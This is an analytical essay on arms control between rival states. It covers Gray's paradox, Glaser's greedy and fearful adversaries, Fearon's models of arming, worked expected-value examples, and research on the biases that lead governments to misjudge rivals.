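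A greedy rival may also shift its effort to weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose each side spends 40 a year on a missile programme and a treaty ends both programmes. The rival moves its 40 to other weapons that serve its purposes three-quarters as well, so it loses the equivalent of 10. The defender spends its 40 on schools and loses the full 40 in military terms. Dodge's main example is the growth in the number and lethality of Soviet strategic warheads after the agreements of 1972, one of which froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads on each missile. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build".

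But the United States was also putting more warheads on its missiles in the 1970s. Similarly, after the Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships, Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers, though neither planned to attack the other. Military planners exploit gaps in treaties whatever their governments want. Dodge goes further, saying that none of America's adversaries reciprocated its cuts after the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with Perkovich's figures, in which Moscow's stockpile fell from about 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic ones.

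The third danger is that the rival reads restraint as a lack of resolve, just as the greedy state in the earlier calculation read the minor concession. A government that cancels a weapon without asking for anything in return runs a greater risk of this than one that trades limits, because in a trade the rival gives something up too. Glynn believed that totalitarian states in the 1970s took American eagerness for arms agreements as weakness. There is little evidence on whether rivals draw such inferences. Jervis considered the American defeat in Vietnam, a much larger possible sign of weak resolve, and found it hard to show that the defeat explained later Soviet moves better than local conditions or growing Soviet power did.

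Some critics worry more about arms control's effect on the defender's own public. Richard Perle, an opponent of arms control who served in Reagan's Defense Department, thought that democracies make sacrifices for defence only when they sense danger, and that every appearance of cooperation with Moscow dulled that sense. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control* (2009) records the remark. Yet American presidents have often had to win support for treaties by funding other weapons. Perkovich quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in early 1972 that the administration was using its arms talks with Moscow to push Congress into much more spending.

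### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), Gray made a general rule of these complaints. He drew on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the American–Soviet talks that began in 1969. Treaties, on his account, reflected how countries were already getting on. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, quotes his conclusion that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, gives a similar summary: arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it. Gray called this the arms control paradox. It rests on four premises:

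1. States need arms control only when they are hostile enough that they might fight.
2. States that hostile will not accept limits on the weapons that matter to them, or will not keep to them.
3. States on good terms will accept limits, but the limits achieve little because the states were unlikely to fight anyway.
4. Limits on arms cannot make hostile states less hostile.

The claim that only hostile states need arms control is roughly right if arms control is meant to prevent war, but it can have other purposes. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought war between the superpowers was so unlikely that arms control should focus on saving money.

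The claim that hostile states will not accept limits is too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed major agreements in 1972, when they were still rivals. It is also hard to reconcile with Dodge's complaint that adversaries use negotiations to restrain the American programmes that trouble them most, which they can do only if the two sides reach agreements. Gray could answer that hostile states sign only treaties that fail to make anyone safer, but he would then have to show this treaty by treaty. Many arms control theorists reply that even enemies share some military interests, above all in avoiding nuclear war.

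Agreements between friendly states can be useful because they may still be in force when relations worsen. Washington and Moscow signed the New START treaty in 2010, when relations were fairly good, and completed its reductions in 2018 despite Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired with no successor, which is roughly what Gray would have predicted.

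Gray's argument also works best if countries are either enemies or friends. Let h be the level of hostility, from 0 for close friends to 1 for states on the brink of war. Suppose the value of an agreement is h and the chance of getting one is 1 − h. The expected value is then h(1 − h), which is zero at both extremes, as Gray says, but reaches a maximum of 0.25 when h is 0.5. The paradox holds at every level of hostility only if agreement becomes impossible at about the point where it starts to be useful. Gray's cases may show that this happens often, but it is not logically necessary.

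The paradox depends most on the premise that limits cannot reduce hostility. Without that premise, it describes only a single moment, because two hostile states might agree on something minor, become slightly less hostile, and then be able to agree on something that matters. Perkovich has this process in mind when he says that political relations and arms control "operate synergistically". Gray in effect assumes that c is zero in the equation g = G + cy, which made a country's grievance depend partly on its rival's arms.

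That assumption already takes the deterrence model's view that hostility causes armament. The paradox therefore cannot serve as independent evidence against the spiral model, because anyone who thinks that arms cause hostility will reject the assumption. It needs historical support, and the American–Soviet case provides some. Jervis, who thought arms control could do more than Gray allowed, wrote in 1991 that its recent success owed less to technical ingenuity or the balance of power than to changes inside the Soviet Union. He even came to argue that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. This conclusion stunned the historian Gavin, as he writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

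Payne also quotes Harold Brown, who said in 1994 that the political relationship drove arms control "much more than the other way around". This wording allows some effect in the other direction. If c is small but above zero, arms control between enemies will usually improve relations a little, and Gray's "must fail" should be weakened to "will seldom do much". The effect may also vary between rivalries. The German fleet was one of Britain's main grievances against Germany before 1914, so a limit on warships might have improved their relations more than a limit on missiles improved those between Washington and Moscow.

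Gray's observation that treaties follow the state of political relations does not settle whether hostility drives armament or armament drives hostility, since treaties and warmer relations would appear together in both cases. A better test would be a rivalry in which arms rose or fell for an outside reason, such as a budget crisis or a new technology, while the political dispute stayed the same. If hostility then rose or fell with the arms, Gray's premise would be wrong for that rivalry.

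Trachtenberg applies the paradox to present-day Russia and China, and his case depends on what their leaders want. He cites a November 2024 speech in which Vladimir Putin described an "irreconcilable struggle" over a new world order. Perkovich cites a February 2023 interview in which Putin said that the West wanted to break up Russia, and that the Russian people might not survive in their present form if it succeeded. Putin sounds ambitious in the speech and fearful in the interview, though either may have been propaganda. The two writers disagree similarly about China's nuclear build-up. Trachtenberg thinks it supports a drive for global dominance, while Perkovich thinks China is partly trying to protect its missiles from an American first strike.

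## How the type of adversary decides what arms control can do

Putin may have been sincere in both the ambitious speech and the fearful interview. A government can want a neighbour's land and also fear an attack, and Glaser argued in 1992 that such states are the most important case that the spiral and deterrence models leave out. He treats an adversary's greed and its insecurity as separate traits, each a matter of degree.

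Greed and fear can also reinforce each other. A government may excuse its expansion as self-defence for so long that it comes to believe the excuse. Or its expansion may drive its neighbours into an alliance, which it then mistakes for an unprovoked attempt to encircle it.

Glaser examines what he calls the political consequences of military strategy, meaning its effects on the adversary's basic goals and view of the defender's resolve. These are separate from military effects, such as whether an invasion would succeed. The table gives the likely political effect of three policies on three kinds of adversary.

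| Adversary | Build up | Restrain alone | Limit by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | Fear and hostility grow. | Fear eases, and hostility may fall. | Fear eases on both sides, so détente is possible. |
| Greedy state that feels safe | Its aims stay the same, but it becomes more cautious. | Its aims stay the same, and it may press harder. | Its aims stay the same. It has little reason to doubt the defender's resolve if the trade is even. |
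| State that is both greedy and afraid | It expects to gain less by attacking but is more afraid to wait. The result could go either way. | It is less afraid but may see an opportunity. | Fear eases, and no opportunity appears if the defender stays strong enough. The greed remains. |

An arms control agreement can reduce a rival's fear but does little about its greed, so it can cause détente only to the extent that fear is causing the hostility. Fear could account for most of a security seeker's hostility. A treaty with a greedy state that feels safe might save money or make a crisis less dangerous, but the hostility would continue.

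One way around this limit is to change which faction runs the rival government, which Glaser thinks military policy can do. A state's build-up helps hard-liners in the rival country win arguments at home, while its restraint helps moderates. The rival's aims could therefore change without any official changing their mind. Moderates there can try to explain away a foreign build-up as a reply to their own country's earlier one, but Glaser doubts that they can keep this up for long unless the other side soon reciprocates their restraint. This also requires moderates to be close to power, which they were not in Germany in 1938.

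A security seeker can have good reason to arm against a greedy state even when the greedy state misreads no one. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) analyses a race between a security seeker and a greedy state that know each other's aims. If only the security seeker builds, the race ends peacefully. If only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts what it wants. If both keep building, they reach a level at which neither can profit from an attack. Fearon finds that war is not very likely overall. He also finds that the security seeker arms more on average, so an outsider who took the larger arsenal as a sign of greed would suspect the wrong state. The greedy state arms less because it has no reason to pay for a large army it will not be able to use.

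### When the rival is both greedy and afraid

A state with both motives is hard to deal with because the remedy for one strengthens the other. Suppose a build-up lowers what the rival expects to gain from attacking by 3 points, but also frightens it into expecting to be 5 points worse off if it waits. Attacking has then become 2 points more attractive relative to waiting, even though the defender is stronger. If the defender tries restraint instead, the rival has less to fear from waiting but more to gain from attacking. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser concludes that restraint alone would probably be too risky against such a state.

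Glaser's example is Russia before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If Russia wanted Ukraine well before NATO considered admitting it, and later also came to fear having NATO on its border, he thinks the West probably never had a good option. Giving up NATO's expansion might have delayed an invasion without preventing it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. In 2008 NATO promised Ukraine eventual membership but did not admit it then, which may have frightened Russia without protecting Ukraine. Anyone who assumes that Russia was only greedy, or only afraid, can find a policy that should have worked.

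In the 1992 article, Glaser distinguishes offensive from defensive strategies and unilateral from bilateral ones, which helps with a mixed adversary. A bilateral strategy uses arms control to achieve the defender's military aims, while a unilateral strategy relies on the defender's own forces and on alliances against the adversary. The two distinctions are independent, so a country can build up its forces unilaterally and still do so only for defence. Glaser observes that a purely defensive unilateral strategy has most of the features of a cooperative one.

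"Build up" in the table therefore covers very different policies. If the defender in the example bought coastal guns and mines instead of landing ships, it might still take 3 points off the rival's gains from attacking without adding to the rival's fears. The type of weapon matters more here than the amount. Glaser also separates offensive weapons that a country needs for its security from those it could do without, because a rival finds the unneeded ones more threatening. A country can have innocent reasons for buying these, such as lobbying by its army or wanting a bargaining chip for arms talks. But a rival has to know a good deal about the defender's politics to see this, and it may decide that the weapons are for attack.

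This remedy fails when the rival believes it is entitled to the territory in question. China regards Taiwan as part of its homeland. Weapons that could only defend the island would still reduce China's ability to coerce it, and might make Taiwan more willing to declare independence. Glaser writes in Foreign Affairs that the conflict over Taiwan is strictly a dispute over the status quo, which a security dilemma makes worse. He thinks Washington can either strengthen its commitment to the island or abandon it, and that both options are bad.

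Agreements become more useful when a country cannot defend itself with plainly defensive weapons. Glaser argues that even if offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a treaty with good inspections can assure each side that the other is not starting a build-up, so neither arms out of fear of falling behind. A treaty can also ban the weapons that help an attacker most. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile, which made it easier to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground. Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had done so.

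Such treaties are also the hardest to reach. When attack has a large advantage, a little cheating can be disastrous, so governments demand more assurance than inspectors can give. This is a military version of Gray's paradox. Glaser suggests easing it by letting the treaty permit additional defensive systems, so that a country can survive its rival's cheating long enough to respond.

### Deciding without knowing the type

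A government usually has to choose a policy before it knows what kind of adversary it faces. Suppose the rival is a security seeker with probability p, and otherwise a greedy state. Compared with continuing to build, restraint gains B points against a security seeker, mainly by avoiding a spiral. It loses L points against a greedy state, which may exploit it. The expected gain from restraint is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive when:

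p > L/(B + L)

If B = 10 and L = 30, the government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the rival is a security seeker is above 75 per cent. It could instead take a smaller step, such as halting missile production for a year but keeping the factory open, which would reassure a frightened rival less but also give a greedy one less to exploit. If B = 4 and L = 2 for this step, it is worth taking if the government thinks that chance is above one in three.

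The two analysts in the foreign ministry can therefore disagree about the freeze even if they agree about the adversary. Suppose both put the chance that the rival is a security seeker at 60 per cent, and both think a successful freeze would be worth 10 points. One thinks a failed freeze would do 10 points of harm, so her threshold is 50 per cent and she supports it. The other thinks it would do 30, so his threshold is 75 per cent and he opposes it. Better intelligence about the rival's motives might not resolve their disagreement unless it moved their estimate above 75 per cent or below 50. They need to discuss how badly the rival could hurt their country if the freeze failed.

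Their estimates of L might differ partly because they disagree about reputation. In the deterrence model, a retreat on one issue makes a country's threats less credible everywhere else, which raises L. Glaser notes that in the spiral model, a country's credibility on one issue has little connection to its credibility on another. Someone who fears losing only the province will have a much lower L than someone who fears losing every ally that learns of the retreat. L also depends on geography and technology. Being a few missiles short does less harm if the province is easy to defend.

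If both analysts agree that B = 4 and L = 2 for the smaller step, they should accept it at a 60 per cent chance that the rival is just afraid. Its expected value is then 1.6 points, while the more cautious analyst would expect the full freeze to lose 6. Small steps can win support from people who disagree about the larger stakes, which may be why governments so often begin with them. At 90 per cent, however, even the more cautious analyst would expect the full freeze to gain 6 points and the smaller step only 3.4. On his figures, the full freeze becomes the better choice at about 82 per cent, so a government that has passed the 75 per cent threshold may still do better with the smaller step. These calculations also don't include what the rival's response to a small step might reveal about its motives.

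With the same numbers, a government facing a mixed adversary should choose the same policy as one unsure of its adversary's type. Suppose the government knows that its rival is both greedy and afraid, and that restraint has its full effect on each motive. The full freeze then gains 10 and loses 30, for a net loss of 20, while the smaller step gains 4 and loses 2, for a net gain of 2. If the government instead thought a pure security seeker and a pure greedy state equally likely, it would expect to lose 10 from the freeze and gain 1 from the smaller step. The smaller step is the best policy in both cases. Glaser says that the two situations can call for the same policies, though he treats them as distinct concepts. One practical difference is that good intelligence could resolve the government's uncertainty, but a mixed adversary would still have both motives.

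B and L must include military as well as political effects. Glaser warns that when he favors cooperation, he is considering only its political consequences, which the military benefits of competing may outweigh. In an extreme case, a frightened rival may misperceive the defender so badly that war is unavoidable, and the defender should then prepare to fight. People who believe in the spiral model sometimes overlook that it may be too late to reassure a rival, even if they are right about why it is hostile.

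### Common interests between enemies

In the 1950s, Jervis recalls in his 1991 article, most people who worked on disarmament thought either that it had to wait until the superpowers were on better terms or, more often, that it would itself improve relations. Around 1960, the founders of modern arms control, including the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, proposed a less ambitious kind of agreement, with limits that would be useful to countries that remained enemies.

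Jervis reduces their theory to two postulates. The first, which he calls fundamental, is that hostile states "almost always have important interests of military policy in common". Many people already accepted that Washington and Moscow could find something to negotiate about. The claim that the two had major reasons to cooperate over their weapons was surprising, because most people thought they conflicted most in that area.

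The second postulate is that arms control and a country's military policy are compatible. Schelling and Halperin thought that nearly every aim of arms control was also an aim of sensible military planning. This makes sense if, as Brodie wrote in 1946, the chief purpose of armed forces is now to avert wars. A general with that purpose may be glad that the enemy's missiles are hard to destroy, whereas one who only wanted to win wars would see anything that made the enemy safer as a loss.

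The reason is what Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose peace is worth 0 to a state, striking first is worth −10, and being struck first is worth −40. The state prefers peace, but if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the enemy is about to attack, it does better to strike. If the enemy sees it preparing, the enemy has more reason to strike too. Now suppose both sides put their missiles in submarines, so that striking first is worth −20 and being struck first is worth −30. The state will then hold back unless it thinks the chance of an attack is more than two in three. Arms controllers call this weaker incentive to strike first "crisis stability".

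None of this requires either side to be a security seeker, since even a greedy state does not want a war that leaves it worse off. Jervis points out that even in the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other and at first limited their bombing of each other's cities, although miscalculation may have contributed to this restraint. He thinks nuclear weapons gave adversaries more interests in common, because both sides had to avoid an all-out war.

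The second postulate is more doubtful when the rival is greedy. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and some strategists argued that the promise was believable only if an American first strike could destroy many Soviet missiles. If neither superpower could gain by striking first, they reasoned, Moscow could attack Europe with conventional forces and trust Washington not to start a nuclear war over it. They therefore thought that crisis stability, a goal of arms control, was bad military policy.

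Jervis replies that a limited war might get out of control even if neither side wanted it to. Towards the end of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried more about human error than about Soviet intentions. A Soviet officer in Cuba had ordered an American spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Because such accidents can happen, a conventional attack on Europe would have carried some risk of nuclear war even if both sides' missiles were safe from attack, and that risk could deter Moscow.

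Jervis accepts that if the risk of losing control is what restrains governments, arms control could remove too much of that risk. Leaders who thought crises were safe would provoke more of them and act more boldly once they began. He regards this as a distant problem. A more immediate obstacle is that a government may believe it can deter its rival only by having superior forces for destroying the rival's weapons. Two countries cannot both be superior, so if either holds this belief, arms control between them is pointless or even dangerous, whatever their motives.

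Jervis's main criticism is that arms controllers paid too much attention to weapons and too little to politics. He can find hardly any wars that both sides, once the fighting began, would gladly have ended by returning to the prewar situation. American planners did not worry that Britain's nuclear forces were vulnerable to an American attack, because the two countries had nothing to fight about. He sees much truth in the old Soviet complaint that Americans studied the military causes of war and neglected the wider relationship.

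The theory also left out how a state expects to fare if peace continues. In the example with submarines, peace was worth 0. If the state expects to be steadily weakened, so that peace is worth −15, it will strike even if it thinks an attack is only one-third likely. If peace is worth −25, it will strike even if it is sure that no attack is coming. A treaty that deals only with missiles would not change that motive. But if war were a hundred times as damaging, a state that valued peace at −25 would still wait unless it thought an attack was about two-thirds likely. Jervis similarly concedes that the theory has considerable validity when war would be enormously damaging.

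He also asks why arms controllers, who understood that insecurity could cause a war within hours, rarely asked whether American policy was making the Soviet Union less secure over the years. He answers that they probably shared the common belief that Moscow wanted to expand more than it feared attack. If so, the classic theory of arms control was based largely on the deterrence model's view of the adversary. Its failure to produce détente would then be poor evidence against the spiral model, because arms controllers had designed it for a rival whose hostility they did not expect to change.

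### When arms make peace too expensive

In Jervis's argument, the value of peace depends on politics, whereas in Fearon's (2018) *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* it depends on arms. In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter its rival, take territory, and get its way in other disputes. But a state that spends heavily on deterrence has less left to enjoy, so peace is worth less to it and war looks better by comparison. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too.

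Nobody in this story has to be uncertain about anyone's aims. Suppose each of two states has an income of 10 a year and pays 1 a year for each unit of arms. Either can secretly add one more unit and attack, and its chance of winning is its share of all the arms. The winner ends up with 12 a year and no longer needs an army, and the loser gets nothing. If the cost of the extra unit is small enough to ignore, the choice looks like this:

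| Units of arms on each side | Yearly value of peace | Chance of winning a surprise attack | Expected yearly value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 67% | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 56% | 6.7 |

With no arms, either state could conquer the other with a single secret unit. With four units each, surprise is worth much less, but staying armed in peacetime costs so much that attacking is worth the gamble, since a war could end the competition. With one unit each, neither state attacks. If the two were heading for four units, both would gain from a treaty that held them at one, but a treaty that abolished arms would lead to war. Fearon calls this limit on cooperation the "war constraint".

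Inspections can loosen this constraint. In Fearon's earlier model, two equal states keep building until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, they stop at one unit each. If it needs one and a half times as many, they stop at three, and if it needs only a tenth more, they stop at eleven. The less a state can build before its rival notices, the fewer arms each side needs, so inspections can replace some weapons even between states that already understand each other's aims perfectly.

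It is uncertain how much the cost of arms contributes to real wars. In the example, the states that attack are spending 40 per cent of their income on arms. A country that spends 3 per cent could save very little by fighting, so this incentive should matter most in the heaviest arms races, or for states that were already close to war. Trade may also counteract the incentive. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) studies a similar choice, in which victory locks in a state's gains and ends its arms spending. War also cuts off trade, so a state gives up more by attacking if it earns more from trading with its rival.

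The model also complicates the standard advice to favour defensive weapons. Based on an extension of the model, Trager doubts that an advantage for attack always makes things worse. If those doubts are justified, a treaty that strengthened defence would not always make its members better off.

Fearon's argument fits neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model. Arms help to cause war, as in the spiral model, but without making either state more suspicious of the other's intentions. Explaining one's peaceful motives would therefore not help, since each state already judges the other's motives correctly. In the deterrence model, a greedy state faces a contented defender, whereas here each state would like something that belongs to the other. That desire is the same at every level of arms in the example, yet the states fight at four units and stay at peace at one. A limit on arms can thus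 prevent a war with a mildly greedy rival without changing the rival's aims.

This makes "greedy" a less useful label than it seems. If one of these states attacked at four units, most observers would conclude that it had always been an aggressor and that a treaty would have been futile. Yet at one unit, the same state with the same desires would have left its neighbour alone, and observers would have called it a security seeker.

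## Why governments misjudge the adversary they face

People often settle on the spiral model or the deterrence model before they have looked closely at the rival. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis suspected that he had done so himself. His interest in the subject deepened in the 1950s, when Democrats were accusing President Eisenhower of missing chances to negotiate and of neglecting American military strength. He later doubted both charges and wondered whether he had adopted his early views partly because, as a Democrat, he wanted reasons to criticise Republicans.

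Other habits of mind can decide just as early how a government sees its adversary. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an article in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argue that common biases favour hawks, who prefer threats and force, over doves, who prefer conciliation. One effect is that leaders exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions. But some habits lead governments to mistake a greedy state for a frightened one.

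### Assuming that the rival knows you are harmless

A government knows its own plans and easily forgets that its rival does not. The psychologist Elizabeth Newton showed a simple version of this mistake in 1990, when she had students tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers could hear the tunes in their heads and expected listeners to recognise about half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120.

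Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a similar case involving Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy on the island had not changed but that China's seemed to have. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said there that China was not changing the status quo and blamed Taiwanese separatists and outside forces. When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, most Americans saw nothing new in it, while China saw a significant escalation.

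A government that thinks its good intentions are obvious will make little effort to prove them, and it will dismiss a rival's complaints, as Acheson and Connally did.

### Blaming the rival's character

People tend to attribute their own behaviour to circumstances and other people's to character. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read essays for and against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew the writers had been assigned a side thought that those who wrote favourable essays liked Castro more. A government that reasons this way will see its own missiles as a response to a dangerous world and its rival's missiles as an expression of the rival's character.

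Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and it may be less universal than they thought. According to Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, American observers attribute behavior to character when a motive is unclear, whereas East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. Yet Abbe reports that Chinese observers judge the United States more harshly than Americans judge China, though she thinks American views may be becoming as harsh. If the bias were the main source of hostility, Chinese observers should be the more charitable ones, so history, propaganda or American conduct must account for much of the Chinese view.

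Abbe also recalls the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and visited the Soviet Union. In 1961 he reported that its people had a distorted picture of America curiously like the American picture of them, which he called a "mirror image". She sees another one today, as Washington and Beijing accuse each other of expansionism. But matching accusations are weak evidence that both are false, since two greedy states would also accuse each other of expansionism.

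### Fitting new evidence to an old belief

Keeping a belief is sometimes reasonable even when some of the evidence goes against it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival is greedy, and the rival then cuts its army. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a security seeker would make such a cut, and a 40 per cent chance that a greedy state would, since it might want to save money. Her estimate that the rival is greedy should fall to 82 per cent, so she should still think it probably is.

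If the rival had refused to make the cut, her estimate should have risen to 96 per cent. Anyone who would have counted a refusal as evidence of greed has to count the cut as at least slight evidence against it.

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, seems to have broken this rule. For *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti examined 434 of Dulles's public statements. He coded about 3,500 assertions about the Soviet Union by how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought it was, and by his overall opinion of it. When Dulles saw less hostility in Soviet policy, he also saw more weakness and failure, but his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed.

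In 1956, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles suggested that the men might go into weapons production and said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. Holsti, borrowing a phrase from Henry Kissinger, called this way of thinking a model of "inherent bad faith". Someone who thinks this way takes a concession as a sign that the rival is either too weak to do harm for now or plotting something, so no amount of restraint can reassure them. If the rival seems weak, the natural response is to keep up the pressure that seems to be working.

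Holsti had only Dulles's public statements, and Dulles may have been less certain in private, since in public he had to hold allies together and persuade Congress. Dulles may also have been largely right about the 1956 cut, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did want to save money and rely more on nuclear weapons. But that would not justify deciding in advance that no cut could be a sign of goodwill.

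Ordinary people discount an enemy's offers too. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told the plan came from Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 per cent when told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this suspicion is reasonable, since a rival is unlikely to propose a plan that hurts it. But a government that discounts every offer this heavily will reject some that would make it safer.

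### Mistaking a greedy state for a frightened one

A government with no wish to conquer anyone may misjudge a rival by imagining itself in the rival's position while keeping its own aims. It believes it would mass troops on a border only if it were afraid, so it assumes that a rival doing the same is afraid too. Abbe finds that American observers are especially prone to project their own point of view in this way.

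Greedy states encourage the error by claiming to be frightened or wronged, which attracts more sympathy than admitting they want more land. Meeting their leaders does not necessarily expose them. After his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but also thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

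Governments also have reasons to hope that a rival is frightened rather than greedy. A conference might be enough to reassure a frightened rival, while a greedy one may force them to raise taxes, conscript young men and perhaps go to war. A government that is short of money or facing an election can therefore be more convinced that its rival is frightened than the evidence warrants.

A charitable view of a rival can be as hard to change as Dulles's view was. Someone who holds it can attribute a fortified border to fear, an annexed province to the need for a buffer against invasion, and a broken promise to hard-liners whom the next concession will weaken. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but a person who always has one ready has, like Dulles, stopped treating the rival's conduct as evidence.

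In July 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait of ruining it by pumping too much oil, and moved troops towards their border. The American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam Hussein on 25 July. He told her that eight years of war with Iran had left Iraq poor and that it now faced an economic campaign. She reported to Washington that his wish for a peaceful settlement was surely sincere, and advised the government to ease off its public criticism of Iraq while it negotiated with Kuwait. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

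Like Glaspie, several Arab leaders were telling Washington that Saddam would not attack. His fear may have been genuine, because Iraq's debts were real. He may have been both greedy and afraid, in which case the mistake was to think that his fear ruled out greed. It is uncertain whether a blunter warning would have stopped him.

Governments can mistakenly trust a greedy state or arm against a frightened one. It is hard to say which error is more common, because the first is easier to see afterwards. When a government trusts a greedy state and is invaded, the mistake is obvious. When it arms against a frightened state, that state becomes hostile, which seems to confirm that the government was right to arm. Histories may therefore exaggerate how often governments make the first error, as at Munich, compared with the second. However, some cases of misplaced trust also went unnoticed because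 the greedy state never had a chance to attack.

Laboratory work suggests that people lean towards suspicion when they judge quickly. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, combined a time-pressure experiment with a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Reagan. It found that intuition favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* adds that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feeling, and so see larger threats. If he is right, a country may become more fearful as it becomes stronger. Intuition can still be right in a given case, as it was for anyone who instinctively distrusted Hitler in 1938 and so judged him better than Chamberlain did after three meetings.

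### Seeing the other side's point of view

Governments may misjudge each other because they cannot see how they look from abroad. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to test whether considering the other country's point of view helps. They found security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Prompting respondents to take the other side's perspective changed which policies they preferred, but often in favour of escalation.

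The result makes sense because imagining an adversary's view can lead to opposite conclusions. An American who imagines how Washington looks from Beijing may realise for the first time that China is frightened. She may also conclude that a country so suspicious of hers must be preparing to fight, and that hers should prepare too. People seem to reach the conclusion that fits their existing views. In three further studies, Kertzer and Renshon found that taking another's perspective made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish.

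However, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, although little of this effect came from a change in how people saw the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. In *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, Baker (2019) uses interviews with former American officials to argue that some officials' capacity for empathy helped calm relations between the United States and Iran.

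Officials looking back may overrate their own insight, but unlike survey respondents, they had contact with the people whose thinking they were trying to understand. Abbe recommends that governments seek information about how a rival sees things, because if they rely on imagination alone, they may only repeat what they already believe.

Reminding people of reasons for calm does not seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' trade, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that distinguishing offensive from defensive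 weapons will ease the security dilemma, but the experiments changed only what people were thinking about. If China replaced missiles that could destroy American ones with missiles that could not, American planners would have less to fear, whatever the public thought.

A real concession might do better than a reminder. A costly signal is an action that a security seeker would take more readily than a greedy state, so it helps a government judge which of the two it faces. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments on the American public to examine how people read such signals. The respondents who needed reassurance least changed their minds most. Suppose, for illustration, that doves initially put the chance that a rival is peaceful at 60 per cent and hawks put it at 30. If a signal raises the doves' estimate to 75 and the hawks' to 32, it reassures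 people on average but widens the gap between the two camps from 30 points to 43. The government that made the concession may then have persuaded only the people who were already on its side.

### From survey respondents to governments

Officials decide whether to build missiles, so it matters whether they think as the public does. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each pair testing the same treatment on political elites and on ordinary people, and found smaller differences than political scientists usually suppose. In a separate experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that legislators differed in how credible they found a signal of resolve, and that their general outlook on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience did.

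Governments also decide in groups, but this may not correct individual errors. In three large experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), groups showed the same hawkish biases as individuals, even when their members were diverse. A later experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less when new information arrived.

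Surveys can show that a way of thinking exists and in which direction it pushes people, but not how far it moves a government. Respondents spend a few minutes on an imagined crisis without secret intelligence, and their answers put neither lives nor their careers at risk. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Their views varied a good deal, yet many perceived "hawkflation" or groupthink around them. If officials with doubts keep quiet, policy could be more hawkish than the views of the people who make it.

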